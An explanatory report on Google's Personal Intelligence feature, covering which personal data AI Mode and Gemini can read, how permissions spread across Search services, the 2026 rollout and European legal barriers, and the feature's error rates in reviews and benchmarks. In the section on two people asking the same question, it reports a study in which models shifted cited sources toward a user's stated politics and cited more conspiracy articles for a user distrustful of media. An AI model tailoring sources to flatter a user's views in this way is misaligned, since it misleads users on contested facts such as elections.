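In AI Mode, Personal Intelligence combines web results with the user's mail, photos and other records in a single answer. Its setting, which is separate from the Gemini app's, also gives many other parts of Google access to the user's data.

Google launched the feature in AI Mode on 22 January 2026, eight days after it reached the Gemini app. Robby Stein of Google Search announced it in *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. It was available through Labs, where people can try experimental Search features. As with the Gemini app, only US subscribers to AI Pro and Ultra could use it, in English and on personal accounts, but here it could connect only to Gmail and Google Photos. Google extended it to free US users in March, according to *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026).

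### A coat for Chicago

In one of Stein's examples, a user needs a new coat for a trip. AI Mode could find the flight confirmation in Gmail, which shows that the trip is to Chicago in March. It could then use this and the brands the user prefers to suggest windproof, versatile coats in a style they like.

Only part of that answer comes from private data. AI Mode also needs public information about Chicago's weather and which coats are in stock, because a flight confirmation and old receipts don't include it. The private facts make a vague request specific, so "a coat for my trip" becomes something like "windproof coat, Chicago, March", perhaps with a brand name.

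Stein does not explain whether Google adds the personal facts to the web search or uses them only afterwards, to choose among the results. The difference could matter a good deal to a small coat maker, because if the search includes the user's usual brand, coats from other makers may never reach the model.

In another example, a family wants things to do on a weekend away. AI Mode finds the location in a hotel booking in Gmail and infers the family's tastes from Google Photos. It then suggests an interactive museum for the children and an old-fashioned ice cream parlor, which it picks because the photo library contains many ice cream selfies.

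Both examples are hypothetical, but Stein also described a real one. When he was looking for sneakers, AI Mode suggested a new style from a brand he had just bought, and he bought the pair "instantly".

In *The Power of Personal Intelligence in Gemini and AI Mode*, search consultant Glenn Gabe (2026) describes testing AI Mode by asking for keyboards, football jerseys, a day out in Princeton and an LED sign like the last one he bought. He was happy with every answer. The Princeton plan included some of his favorite restaurants, and the answer about signs included his own photo of the old one. The tests show that AI Mode can find tastes a person already knows they have, but Gabe did not run ordinary searches for comparison, so it is unclear whether AI Mode's suggestions were better.

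Gabe could click icons in the answers to see which email or photo a personal detail came from. In November, Google promised a "Personalization" icon below every tailored response that will show the context AI Mode used. Users will be able to correct it by replying, for example, "I'm no longer a vegetarian."

### What AI Mode can read now

As of early December 2026, AI Mode can read Gmail, Google Photos and Calendar, and Google is adding Wallet. Google added Calendar on 15 July. *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that AI Mode can take the user's schedule into account and add events to it.

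Stein (2026) announced the Wallet connection on 23 November in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*. AI Mode can use it to suggest ways to cut spending or get more from a linked credit card's rewards. It can read account information but cannot move or invest money, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026).

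Google said that AI Mode would also connect to Drive and the Gemini app "in the coming weeks". With Drive connected, AI Mode could prepare a tax-season plan from a user's documents, spreadsheets and PDFs. The Gemini connection will let a user start on an idea in one product and continue in the other. Part of the Gemini connection may already work, since Schenck (2026) writes in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that AI Mode can see a person's Gemini history.

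Linking the two products could also make their separate settings less effective. Suppose a user connects Drive to Gemini but not to Search. If a Gemini chat includes information from a Drive file, and AI Mode can draw on that chat, the information could still reach Search. Google has not said whether it will prevent this.

The names of the settings are confusing too. At launch, users connected their data under "Connected Content Apps". By November, Newsroom America's instructions called the menu "Connected Apps", which is also the name of the Gemini app's setting. *Google Starts Rolling Out Connected Apps In AI Mode Search* (Southern, 2026) uses the same phrase for outside services, such as the design tool Canva, that people can send tasks to from AI Mode. Connecting Canva lets Google pass a task to another company, whereas connecting Gmail lets Google's Search services read the user's mail.

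### How it differs from the Gemini app

| | Gemini app | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sources to connect | Workspace, Photos, YouTube, Search services, Contacts, Wallet | Gmail, Calendar, Photos; Wallet being added; Drive and the Gemini app announced |
| Where to connect them | Gemini's settings, under Personal Intelligence | Google's Search personalization settings |
| Where Google saves the conversation | Gemini activity, if Keep Activity is on | Search Services History |
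| Main settings required | Keep Activity on most devices | Web & App Activity and Search personalization, or the two settings now replacing them |
| Products that gain access | The Gemini app | All Search services |

Both products also require "Smart features in other Google products" before they can use Gmail.

A user who disconnects Gmail from Gemini may therefore still get answers based on their email in AI Mode, and vice versa. Google does not list Keep Activity as a requirement for AI Mode, so someone who has turned it off to stop Gemini from using their apps could still get personal answers in Search.

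The saved records are separate as well. Someone trying to remove a rejected job offer in Denver from Gemini's answers, as in the earlier example, would have to repeat much of the work in Search. Disconnecting Gmail or deleting the offer letter does not delete what Google has already saved in Search Services History, so the user has to find and delete those entries there.

AI Mode can personalize answers even when no apps are connected. Google is replacing the old Search personalization setting with one called Personalized Recommendations, which draws on a person's profile, past searches and other saved activity. If someone often searches for tennis, for example, Search may rank tennis results higher, and AI Mode may explain physics with a tennis example. A user who wants a more neutral answer has to turn off this setting too.

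In November, Google also said it would tailor AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, to a person's recent searches. Someone planning a trip, for example, could pick up where they left off. People can get these more personal results without opening AI Mode or connecting their email.

### Connecting an app admits all Search services

The invitation to connect Gmail appears in AI Mode, but connecting a source lets all Search services access it, according to Google's help page on Connected Content Apps. Besides AI Mode, these services include Maps, Shopping and the Discover feed of suggested articles.

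A person who connects Gmail to get help choosing a coat thus also allows Maps to read their hotel bookings and Shopping to read their receipts. Discover could select articles based on an email about a new baby or a diagnosis. The help page does not say that these services already use mail this way, and all its examples come from AI Mode. But the user has given permission in advance, and the page describes no way to limit that permission to AI Mode.

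On the same page, Google asked users to connect "Google Workspace", at first only for Gmail, and said Calendar and Drive would come later. It is unclear whether people who agreed then will have to agree again when Drive arrives. According to the November announcement, users choose which apps to link and can disconnect them at any time.

Google changed its privacy policy in October so that it can also use information from connected apps to shape the ads in AI Mode (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*).

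### When two people ask the same question

Google has given different people different results for years, but the differences used to be fairly small. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2013 audit by Hannak and colleagues, in which about 11.7% of Google results differed between users. The differences came from location and whether the person was signed in, while age and gender had no substantial effect. Two people who disagreed about something could search for it and see mostly the same links.

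When answers are personalized, two people who ask the same question may see different sources, which the software has already summarized for them. This is useful when one needs a coat for Chicago and the other for Miami, but more worrying when both ask whether fraud will decide an election.

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested questions of that kind. He asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and gave them the same ten search results for each question. He varied only a short note about the user, such as "The user likes to read" followed by a publisher's name. He ran 3,000 trials, including a control with no note.

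Naming a publisher made it 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. With one model, GPT-6 Luna, a right-leaning publisher was among them in 58% of answers, up from 8%. A note that the user was a Republican also moved the citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the user was a Democrat had no significant effect compared with the control.

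Another note described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that note, the models cited articles containing misinformation or conspiracy theories 6.3 percentage points more often on average. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. A model may cite an article to reject it, but the reader still sees the link.

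It is unclear how far these results apply to AI Mode. Hagar tested no Google models, and he told the models each preference directly, while Google's software might have to infer it from newsletters and past searches. In his experiment, the weaker clue that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, jobs associated with opposite parties, produced no significant shift. But Hagar also kept the search results fixed, so if AI Mode uses personal facts in the search itself, two people's sources could differ more than they did in his experiment.

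Some evidence also comes from real accounts. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 Gemini users and 400 ChatGPT users paste the same 13 prompts into their chatbots, then compared the replies with those of the same models without a user account. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without an account and 35% of the time for real users. Personal data may not explain the whole gap, since a consumer app can also give the model different instructions. The experiment also predates Personal Intelligence, so Gemini had much less to draw on.

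### What publishers and brands can still measure

Companies that depend on Google for visitors practice search engine optimization (SEO), adapting their pages to appear prominently in results. To check whether it works, they often use tools that run a list of searches and record which sites come up. The tools' test accounts lack personal data such as family photos or a flight to Chicago, and Gabe argues that the tools cannot capture answers tailored to a real person's data.

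A company could fill test accounts with invented emails, much as Hagar invented facts about his users, but it would not know how many customers each account represents. It would also have to repeat every search. Generative systems vary their output even when the input is identical (Askour and Merimi, 2026, *When More Data Is Not Enough*), so a single difference between two accounts may be chance. With ten accounts and ten repeats, a list of 500 searches would become 50,000 searches.

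Searches may also become less informative. *Google makes Personal Intelligence free in AI Mode and Gemini*, an assessment by the search agency Momentic, predicts that people will type shorter queries because Google already has the details. A retailer learns much less about demand from "coat for my trip" than from "windproof coat for Chicago in March".

Momentic also expects fewer people to click through to websites. The closest evidence is about AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) covers 68,879 searches by 900 people, who clicked a result link on 8% of visits with an AI Overview and 15% of visits without one. Part of that gap may come from the queries themselves, since longer ones and those that begin with a question word are more likely to produce an overview. At least half of the pages AI Overviews cite carry display ads, according to *Measuring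 Google AI Overviews* (2026), so their publishers lose income when readers stop at the summary. Neither figure shows whether personal data makes the loss larger.

Personalization will probably affect publishers unequally. When Gabe asked the Gemini app for news from his favorite publications, it identified them correctly, and he warned publishers that this could affect their articles' visibility. If AI Mode favors familiar names as strongly as Hagar's models did, newspapers with loyal readers will gain and those that relied on new readers finding them through Search will lose.

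Lesser-known brands already have a similar problem. For *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) collected 19,200 answers to shopping questions for the Italian market from three AI search systems, one of them using Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The most popular fifth of brands were cited 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. In a separate experiment, models ranked the same product page lower when it had an invented brand name, and optimizing the text for AI systems barely helped.

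Connected apps could make this better or worse. AI Mode might recommend a small shoemaker because the shopper has a receipt from it, though a model relying on general knowledge would never suggest it. But the sneakers recommended to Stein came from a brand he had just bought from, and a shopper whose inbox mentions only famous brands may see even more of them.

Montti (2026) wrote in *Google's Expansion Of Personal Intelligence Will Change SEO*, after the November announcement, that connecting Google's products in this way could fundamentally change SEO. Gabe advises companies to build a brand that people seek out and to try Personal Intelligence themselves. Site owners' results may not be typical, because their inboxes are probably full of mail about their own company.

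## Where has it spread since, and why not to Europe?

During 2026 Google extended Personal Intelligence from paying subscribers in the United States to free users in most of the world, and from the Gemini app and Search to its web browser and cars. It still does not offer the Gemini app's version in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and it has not explained why. EU law lets a company combine a person's data if that person consents, but the consent must meet conditions that Google's current settings may not satisfy.

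### From subscribers to free users

On 17 March, Google dropped the subscription requirement in the United States. Free users could connect their apps to AI Mode that day, and Google began a gradual rollout to free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome.

Google's examples that day were mostly about shopping and travel. A passenger with a short layover could get restaurant ideas that allowed for the foods they like and the walk between their gates. Someone with a faulty device could describe the problem without knowing the model, and get instructions for the one named on their receipt. The device example makes a good case for the feature because the right steps depend on the model, which the owner has forgotten but Gemini can find in their inbox.

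Google began expanding Personal Intelligence abroad in April. Google Japan announced on 14 April that the Gemini app's version would reach users there within a week, according to anoni.net's *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026). That month Google also opened it to subscribers in most other countries, in every language the app supports. Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* reported that the cheaper AI Plus plan included the feature and that free users would get it within weeks. By September, AI Plus cost $4.99 a month, about a quarter of the lowest price for the feature at launch, according to TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026).

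On 19 May, at its I/O developer conference, Google said it was expanding Personal Intelligence in AI Mode to "nearly 200 countries and territories across 98 languages", with no subscription needed (Google, *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026).

Gemini in Chrome took longer to spread. Dent (2026) reported in *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* that it reached Latin America, the Middle East and Africa in June. It is unclear whether Personal Intelligence came with it in every country.

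### Pictures and cars

On 29 June, Google brought Personal Intelligence to image creation in the Gemini app for most personal accounts in the United States, according to *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* (Washenko, 2026). Before that, a person who wanted a cartoon of their family had to find and upload a suitable photo. With Google Photos connected, Gemini can find the photo itself and place the user and what Google calls their "loved ones" in new scenes and artistic styles, even if those relatives have never used Gemini.

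Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on a car's screen and lets the driver control them by voice, followed on 20 October. Drivers can ask for a flight update, directions to an appointment or a restaurant that suits their tastes, according to *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel* (Priyadarshini, 2026). *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Google also promised to bring the feature to cars that run its software without a phone "in the coming months".

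Mistakes are harder to catch in a car. A user at a desk can open the email an answer came from, but a driver who hears the wrong address for a dentist will probably follow the directions.

### Assistants that start work by themselves

At I/O in May, Google also announced two products that use connected data without the user having to ask a question. One of them, Daily Brief, prepares a morning digest. Overnight, Gemini goes through the user's inbox, calendar and tasks, picks out what seems urgent and suggests next steps. Users can rate a digest with a thumbs up or down to influence later ones. Daily Brief launched in the United States for AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers who had connected their Google apps.

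Gemini Spark goes further by carrying out tasks. It runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) gives the example of checking each month's credit card statement for new or hidden subscription fees. Spark can also watch an inbox for messages from a child's school and send both parents a list of deadlines. Google designed it to ask before it spends money or sends an email.

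Spark began with a small group of testers, and Google planned to open it to US Ultra subscribers a week later. In July it reached more than 160 countries. By September, according to TNW, US subscribers could have it do tasks on websites through Chrome, using their saved passwords and logged-in accounts.

Google has since renamed Spark's functions Gemini Tasks. On 3 December, Simons (2026) reported in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* that Google had added 184 markets to the six where Tasks was already available: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. This seems to conflict with the July figure of 160 countries. The most likely explanation is that the July figure applied to subscribers and the six countries to free users.

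Two other launches in November are easy to confuse with Personal Intelligence. One extended Gemini Intelligence, a set of Android features that includes custom widgets, to phones such as the Pixel 10 (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*). The other is a beta that lets Gemini operate food-delivery and ride apps inside a virtual phone, with the user confirming the order. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the beta had reached the United Kingdom, India and Japan. British users can have Gemini order food, but it cannot use their past restaurant bookings in Gmail to choose the restaurant.

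### How many people use it

Google has not said how many people have connected an app to Personal Intelligence. In March, it said only that people were "appreciating the highly tailored help" and asking new types of questions. In May, it reported more than 900 million monthly users for the Gemini app, up from 400 million a year earlier, and more than 1 billion for AI Mode. Both totals include people who have left Personal Intelligence off and people in countries where they cannot turn it on.

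### Where it is still missing

In late November, the Gemini app's version was still unavailable in Nigeria, as well as in the three excluded European areas. Reports of the April rollout did not mention Nigeria, but Google's feature page had added it to the exclusions by July.

Availability in Search is less clear, because Google did not name its "nearly 200 countries and territories" in May. They seem to leave out Europe. Google says people use the Gemini app in 230 countries, and subtracting the 30 members of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom leaves 198. This is only a hint, because AI Mode may not cover the same 230 places.

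Personal Intelligence's availability in Nigeria probably differs between Search and the Gemini app. TechCabal's *Everything announced at the Google I/O 2026* (2026) took the May announcement to include the country, but found that Google's subscription page, dated the same day, still listed the feature as available only in the United States. It advised Nigerians to treat the feature as announced but not yet confirmed.

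On 1 November, anoni.net found that people could connect their apps to Search in places including Hong Kong, Japan, Macau, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but not in mainland China. People in some regions could not connect Google Photos. Ask Maps, which answers questions about places and routes in conversation, could use Gmail only in India, Indonesia and Japan among the Asian countries on Google's list.

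Gemini can remember Europeans' past chats, but according to Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini ‘Memories’ in Germany and the EEA*, the European version does not use Gmail, Photos, search history or YouTube history. A German user who tells Gemini about a trip to Lisbon can get advice that takes the trip into account, but Gemini will not find it in their email.

TNW pointed out that European subscribers pay the same prices as Americans but don't get Spark, the feature Google uses to sell the plans. From the autumn, they get other additions, such as voice tools in Gmail and an image editor.

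### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and Google is one of them. It singles out certain "core platform services" that many businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services, or using data from one in another, unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented.

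Google already offers Europeans such a choice. They can link all, some or none of the seven services listed in Google's *About DMA & your linked services*: Search, YouTube, Google Play, Chrome, Shopping, Maps and its advertising services. Linked services "can share personal data with each other" for purposes such as personalizing content and ads.

Gmail, Google Photos and the Gemini app are not on that list, so Article 5(2) would affect some uses of Personal Intelligence more than others. The table applies the rule to Google's examples, though a regulator could interpret the rule differently.

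| What the user asks for | Data that Google would combine | Does Article 5(2) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini finds a hotel booking | Gmail with the Gemini app | Probably not, since neither is on the list |
| Gemini suggests a new hobby | Search and YouTube history with the Gemini app | Yes |
| AI Mode recommends a coat for a trip | Gmail with Search | Yes |

Even where the rule applies, Google can go ahead if the user agrees. Personal Intelligence is already opt-in, but its one-tap setup and single permission for all Search services may not give users a specific enough choice. Google might have to split up that permission for Europe, which would make setup longer and the feature less convenient.

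The law also requires a gatekeeper to wait a year after a user refuses before asking again for the same purpose. In the United States, an Android Central writer complained that Gemini kept asking them to turn on Personal Intelligence. Such repeated prompts could break the rule in the EU, where fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act cannot fully explain the exclusions, because the Act does not apply in the United Kingdom or Switzerland, where Google has also withheld the feature. If the reading in the table is right, Google could also offer Europeans a version that used only Gmail and Photos in the Gemini app, though it would still have to comply with data-protection law.

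### What data-protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. The United Kingdom kept most of its rules after leaving the EU, and Swiss law is similar, so the list of excluded countries matches the reach of data protection law more closely than that of the Digital Markets Act.

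A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. One such basis is consent, which counts only if the person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, after learning what they are agreeing to. It must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. Connecting an app is a clear act, and a user can disconnect it in the same menu, but it is harder to say how many purposes that one act can cover. When Google first opened the Search version, it advised people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they did not want Google to use for training AI models. A person who wanted restaurant suggestions therefore had to accept AI training as well, and European regulators generally expect companies to ask for consent to each purpose separately. The training controls that Google announced in November could remove part of that problem.

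The GDPR also restricts new uses of old data. A company must collect data for stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Someone who opened a Gmail account in 2010 gave Google their messages to deliver and store. Inferring their tastes from fifteen years of those messages is a different purpose, and Google would probably need fresh consent for it.

Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly. An ordinary inbox contains a lot of this data, including appointment reminders from a clinic and receipts for donations to a political party. Google's software cannot easily exclude these messages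 in advance, because it has to process an email to detect sensitive content. The account holder's explicit consent could cover their own data, but not necessarily that of a friend who wrote to them about an illness.

These rules make a European launch difficult, but that does not prove Google held back because of them. Brazil modelled its data-protection law on the GDPR, and Google has not excluded Brazil.

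### What Google has said, and what others infer

Google has come closest to an explanation in remarks about related products. After the December expansion of Tasks, Woodward wrote, "We're hoping to enable it for Europe next… stay tuned!" He gave no date or reason for the delay. In January, Google's competition counsel Clare Kelly told Android Authority (2026) that further rules under the Digital Markets Act would "compromise user privacy, security, and innovation". She was talking about opening Android and search data to competitors, and did not mention Personal Intelligence.

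Reporters have mostly blamed privacy law. Simons wrote that Tasks was missing from Europe "ostensibly due to privacy regulations", which is his inference. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported a similar pattern for language models in general. Google's March 2025 experiment with search history also supports this view. It used far less data than Personal Intelligence does, but was unavailable in the same three parts of Europe.

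TNW suggested instead that Google may benefit from keeping its agent out of Europe. The EU requires Google to let rival assistants on Android match what its own can do, and nobody can compare a rival with a Google product that Europeans cannot buy. This motive may partly explain Spark's absence, but it does not explain the exclusions in Switzerland or Nigeria. The 2025 experiment also came before the Commission opened its case on rival assistants.

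Google has been less cautious with other AI features. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) observed that Google built Gemini into Android in Europe first and dealt with regulators afterwards, whereas Apple kept Siri AI out of the EU when it could not reach an agreement. Google's greater caution with email and photos suggests that it expects more legal trouble over personal data than over competitors' access to Android.

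### What regulators did in 2026

The European Commission opened its case on Android and search data in January and issued two sets of binding measures on 16 July. One requires Google to give competing AI services equal access to features on Android devices, and the other requires it to share search data with rival search engines (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The Android measures cover 11 features, according to Bologa's *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (2026). TNW reports that Google has until July 2027 to let rivals reach comparable functionality.

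Both sets of measures deal with what competitors can do on a phone. Neither approves or forbids Personal Intelligence, which draws mainly on records that Google stores on its own servers. Data-protection authorities have said less. When Google changed its privacy policy in October to let some connected data influence ads, anoni.net looked for a public response from any of them and had found none by 1 November.

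The Android decision may nevertheless bring personal assistants to Europe through Google's rivals. Bologa writes that an assistant may need to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply just to move a meeting, so a rival needs the same tools as Gemini to compete. She argues that competition could improve privacy, since a rival might process the data on the phone or collect less of it, but that users would also be trusting another company with their private information. If Google has not launched Personal Intelligence in the EU when rivals get these tools, one of them could be the first to offer Europeans something like it on an Android phone.

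## How accurate is it, and what mistakes does it make?

Google has not published an error rate for Personal Intelligence. The available evidence comes from Google's own list of known mistakes, tests by a few reviewers, and academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing AI models. Google's models do fairly well at recalling a single fact from a person's records. They do worse when the answer depends on many records or on predicting what the person will want, and they often bring up personal facts unrelated to the question.

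### The mistakes Google lists

In his January 2026 paper, Venkatachary lists eight kinds of mistake. He does not say which stage of the system causes each one, so the last column of this table is a judgment based on his examples.

| Mistake | Google's example | What probably fails |
|---|---|---|
| Over-personalization, or using a personal fact where it doesn't bear on the question | A user with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks | Inference: the fact is right, but Gemini gives it too much weight |
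| Confusing another person's tastes with the user's | Gemini suggests heavy metal concerts because of a receipt for tickets that were a present for the user's brother | Inference: the receipt shows who paid, not who likes the music |
| Incomplete retrieval | A summary of last month's activities covers only a fraction of them | Retrieval |
| Mixed-up dates | Gemini treats an application deadline as past when it is still ahead | Inference: Gemini has the date but places it wrongly |
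| Misread relationships | Gemini takes the user's mother for their grandmother | Inference from ambiguous emails |
| Missed life changes | Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Either: the search may miss the news, or no record of it may exist |
| Taking a receipt for a completed act | Gemini recommends the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day | Either: the search may miss the return, or the model may ignore it |
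| Forgotten corrections | A user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse | Either |

In four of the eight cases, Gemini seems to have the right record but draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a better search would not help. Woodward's example of a parent who goes to the golf course only for their son shows the same mistake. The hundreds of photos correctly place the parent at the course, but Gemini treats being there as enjoying it. More photos make the mistake worse because they look like stronger proof. To find the real reason for the visits, Gemini would need a different kind of record, such as an entry form for a junior tournament in the son's name.

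Gemini has trouble with life changes for a similar reason. A couple who went out for every anniversary may have ten restaurant bookings in Gmail, while their divorce may appear only in a lawyer's letter or not at all. A search for anniversary plans will match the bookings and probably miss the letter.

The returned book should be easier, because most shops confirm refunds by email. But Gemini has to run a second search to find that email, and it will not do so if it treats the order confirmation as conclusive.

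Venkatachary also warned that answers containing a specific photo or a generated picture carry their own risks of error, and said Google would try such answers with trusted testers before releasing them more broadly.

### What reviewers found

In Tremendous' *I tested Google's new Personal Intelligence* (2026), an angel investor gave Gemini three tasks, the first of which was to find the flight number for a trip to Tokyo later that month. Gemini said the investor was flying Japan Airlines to Narita airport, but the booking was with United to Haneda.

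The feature should be best at this kind of lookup, since a single confirmation email normally has the answer. The writer does not explain what went wrong. Gemini may have found an email about a different trip, or missed the booking and made a plausible guess.

The other two tasks went better. Asked for photos from a family visit to Kentucky, Gemini found one of a town square, which the writer thought might be the only picture from the trip. It then listed the company founders the writer had emailed most a year earlier, taking about 30 seconds for a job that would have taken at least half an hour by hand. The writer gave it an A+ for the list. But while the writer could easily tell that the flight was wrong because they already knew the answer, they had forgotten most of the people on the list and would have had trouble noticing if someone was missing.

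Allison Johnson tested the feature for The Verge in January. In *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar* (Johnson, 2026), she called its book suggestions "annoyingly spot-on". Gemini also helped her plan what to do about a lawn she hates by suggesting native plants, putting reminders in her calendar and saving a shopping list in Keep, Google's notes app. She writes that a couple of months earlier, it routinely failed at requests like "Add this to my calendar".

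Gemini's answers to Johnson went wrong on the details of places. When she asked for new bike routes with a coffee stop, it gave her a link to a route it had supposedly created in Google Maps, but the link opened different directions. Another plan sent her along unpaved trails in the woods and into a left turn across several lanes of traffic. When she asked for neighborhoods to photograph, Gemini correctly left out Ballard, having inferred that she used to live there. But it placed a restaurant in the wrong neighborhood, described a café in a building that has none, and recommended a T-shirt shop that Google Maps lists as closed.

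None of those errors is on Google's list, which covers only mistakes about the user. Johnson found that Gemini handled the personal part reliably but got public facts wrong, a problem chatbots already had before they could read users' email. Personalization may make such errors more harmful, since people are more likely to set out for a shop that matches their tastes. Johnson checked so many details that using Gemini "started to feel like more work than it was worth".

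Gemini sometimes brings unwanted personal details into its answers. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, Amanda Caswell describes asking for a chicken recipe and getting an answer that began with the book fair she would attend in September to promote her novel. Something like this happened "nearly every time" until she switched the feature off. She thought the details came from her earlier chats, in which case disconnecting Gmail would not have removed them. Venkatachary describes a similar fault, in which one email about a user's job leads Gemini to build its answers around their being a software engineer.

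For AI Mode, the main hands-on test is still search consultant Glenn Gabe's. He liked all the shopping and travel suggestions he got. His requests called for personal taste, as did Johnson's request for books, but Caswell's recipe request did not, and the investor's flight request had one correct answer. So the reviewers' opinions depend a good deal on what they asked. Each tried only a few prompts on one account, mostly in the feature's first months, on models Google has since replaced.

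### Answers that need several facts

Someone planning dinner on a trip may need Gemini to find four facts: the hotel's address, the arrival time, a friend's diet and a table already booked for the second night. If Gemini finds each fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). To find all four 90% of the time, it would have to find each one about 97.4% of the time.

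The misses may not be independent. If all four facts are in one email thread, the system will tend to find or miss them together, and its success rate could be as high as 90%. If it never misses two at once, the rate falls to 60%. An assistant that seems reliable on single facts can therefore be much less reliable on a plan, and a user who has tested it only with simple questions won't know how much less.

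Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *According to Me*, using data much like what Google's feature uses. Their benchmark contains 6,741 emails, 3,759 photos and 533 videos from about four years of real life. People wrote its 1,038 questions and marked which items contain the answers. One question asks for the total cost of hotel stays, for which the booking emails and final invoices give different amounts. Answering a question takes 1.6 items on average in the main set and 6.3 in a separate hard set, where the items often come from different months.

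A basic system that searches once and then answers found 69% of the necessary items in its top ten results on the main set but only 38% on the hard set, and its score fell from 51% to 16%. No system that had to search for its own evidence reached 20% on the hard set. Google's product probably does better, because Mei and colleagues ran these systems on small open models that could fit on a personal device.

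They also gave larger models exactly the right items, so that no search was necessary.

| Model, given the right evidence | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 55.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a third of the marks on the hard set even though it had all the evidence. Even leading models consistently failed on questions in which a later record overrides an earlier one. The returned book is an example of this, and the result suggests that finding the refund email would not always prevent the mistake.

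The format of the evidence also affected accuracy. Mei and colleagues gave one small model the same items as ordinary sentences and as labeled fields for the time, place and so on. It scored 26% on the hard set with sentences and 47% with fields. Google condenses personal data before Gemini reads it, so the format of those summaries could affect accuracy about as much as the choice of emails.

Gemini can also search again when its first attempt falls short. In one of the systems that Mei and colleagues tested, searching again raised the score on the main set from only 41.5% to 43.5% and made no difference on the hard set. A stronger model would probably make better use of the extra searches.

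*To Memories and Beyond* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models behind the Gemini app when Personal Intelligence launched. Seven volunteers each contributed more than 350 photos and videos, with notes on what was happening and how they felt about it. The researchers used another AI model to turn this material into conversations, then asked 1,629 questions about it.

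Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's whole history, about 123,000 tokens, and it scored 82.6% on questions of fact. With only the relevant records, it scored 85.6%, so the irrelevant ones lowered its score by just three percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini lost 13 points in the same comparison. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 mini short extracts chosen by three memory systems, which store and retrieve facts about a user. It scored between 46.8% and 69.4% with the extracts, compared with 72.6% with the full history.

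This evidence suggests that a recent Gemini model can recall a fact despite a lot of irrelevant material. The bigger danger is that the search misses the relevant record, because in Google's product it has to leave out nearly everything.

Other researchers have tested email and photos separately. *EnronQA* (2025) has 528,304 question-answer pairs about 103,638 emails from 150 inboxes at Enron, an American energy company whose mail became public during an investigation in 2003. That is enough to compare search methods in detail, but its questions need only one step of searching, and old office mail probably contains few of the automated receipts and booking notices that fill a personal inbox today.

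*PhotoBench* (2026) tests search systems on real personal albums and includes requests for photos that don't exist, where the correct answer is that there are none. It found that current systems struggle with personal requests that depend on more than what a picture shows. The investor's question about Kentucky was one of these, because a photo of a town square doesn't show that it was taken on "that trip."

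### Changing tastes and future choices

A system can recall every fact correctly and still give bad advice if the user's tastes have changed. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark that tests for this problem. It contains more than 180 histories of chats between 20 invented people and an AI model. Events in these people's lives change what they like, and about 6,000 queries test whether a model adjusts its answers to these changes. For example, someone who used to ask for running routes might want gentler exercise after an injury.

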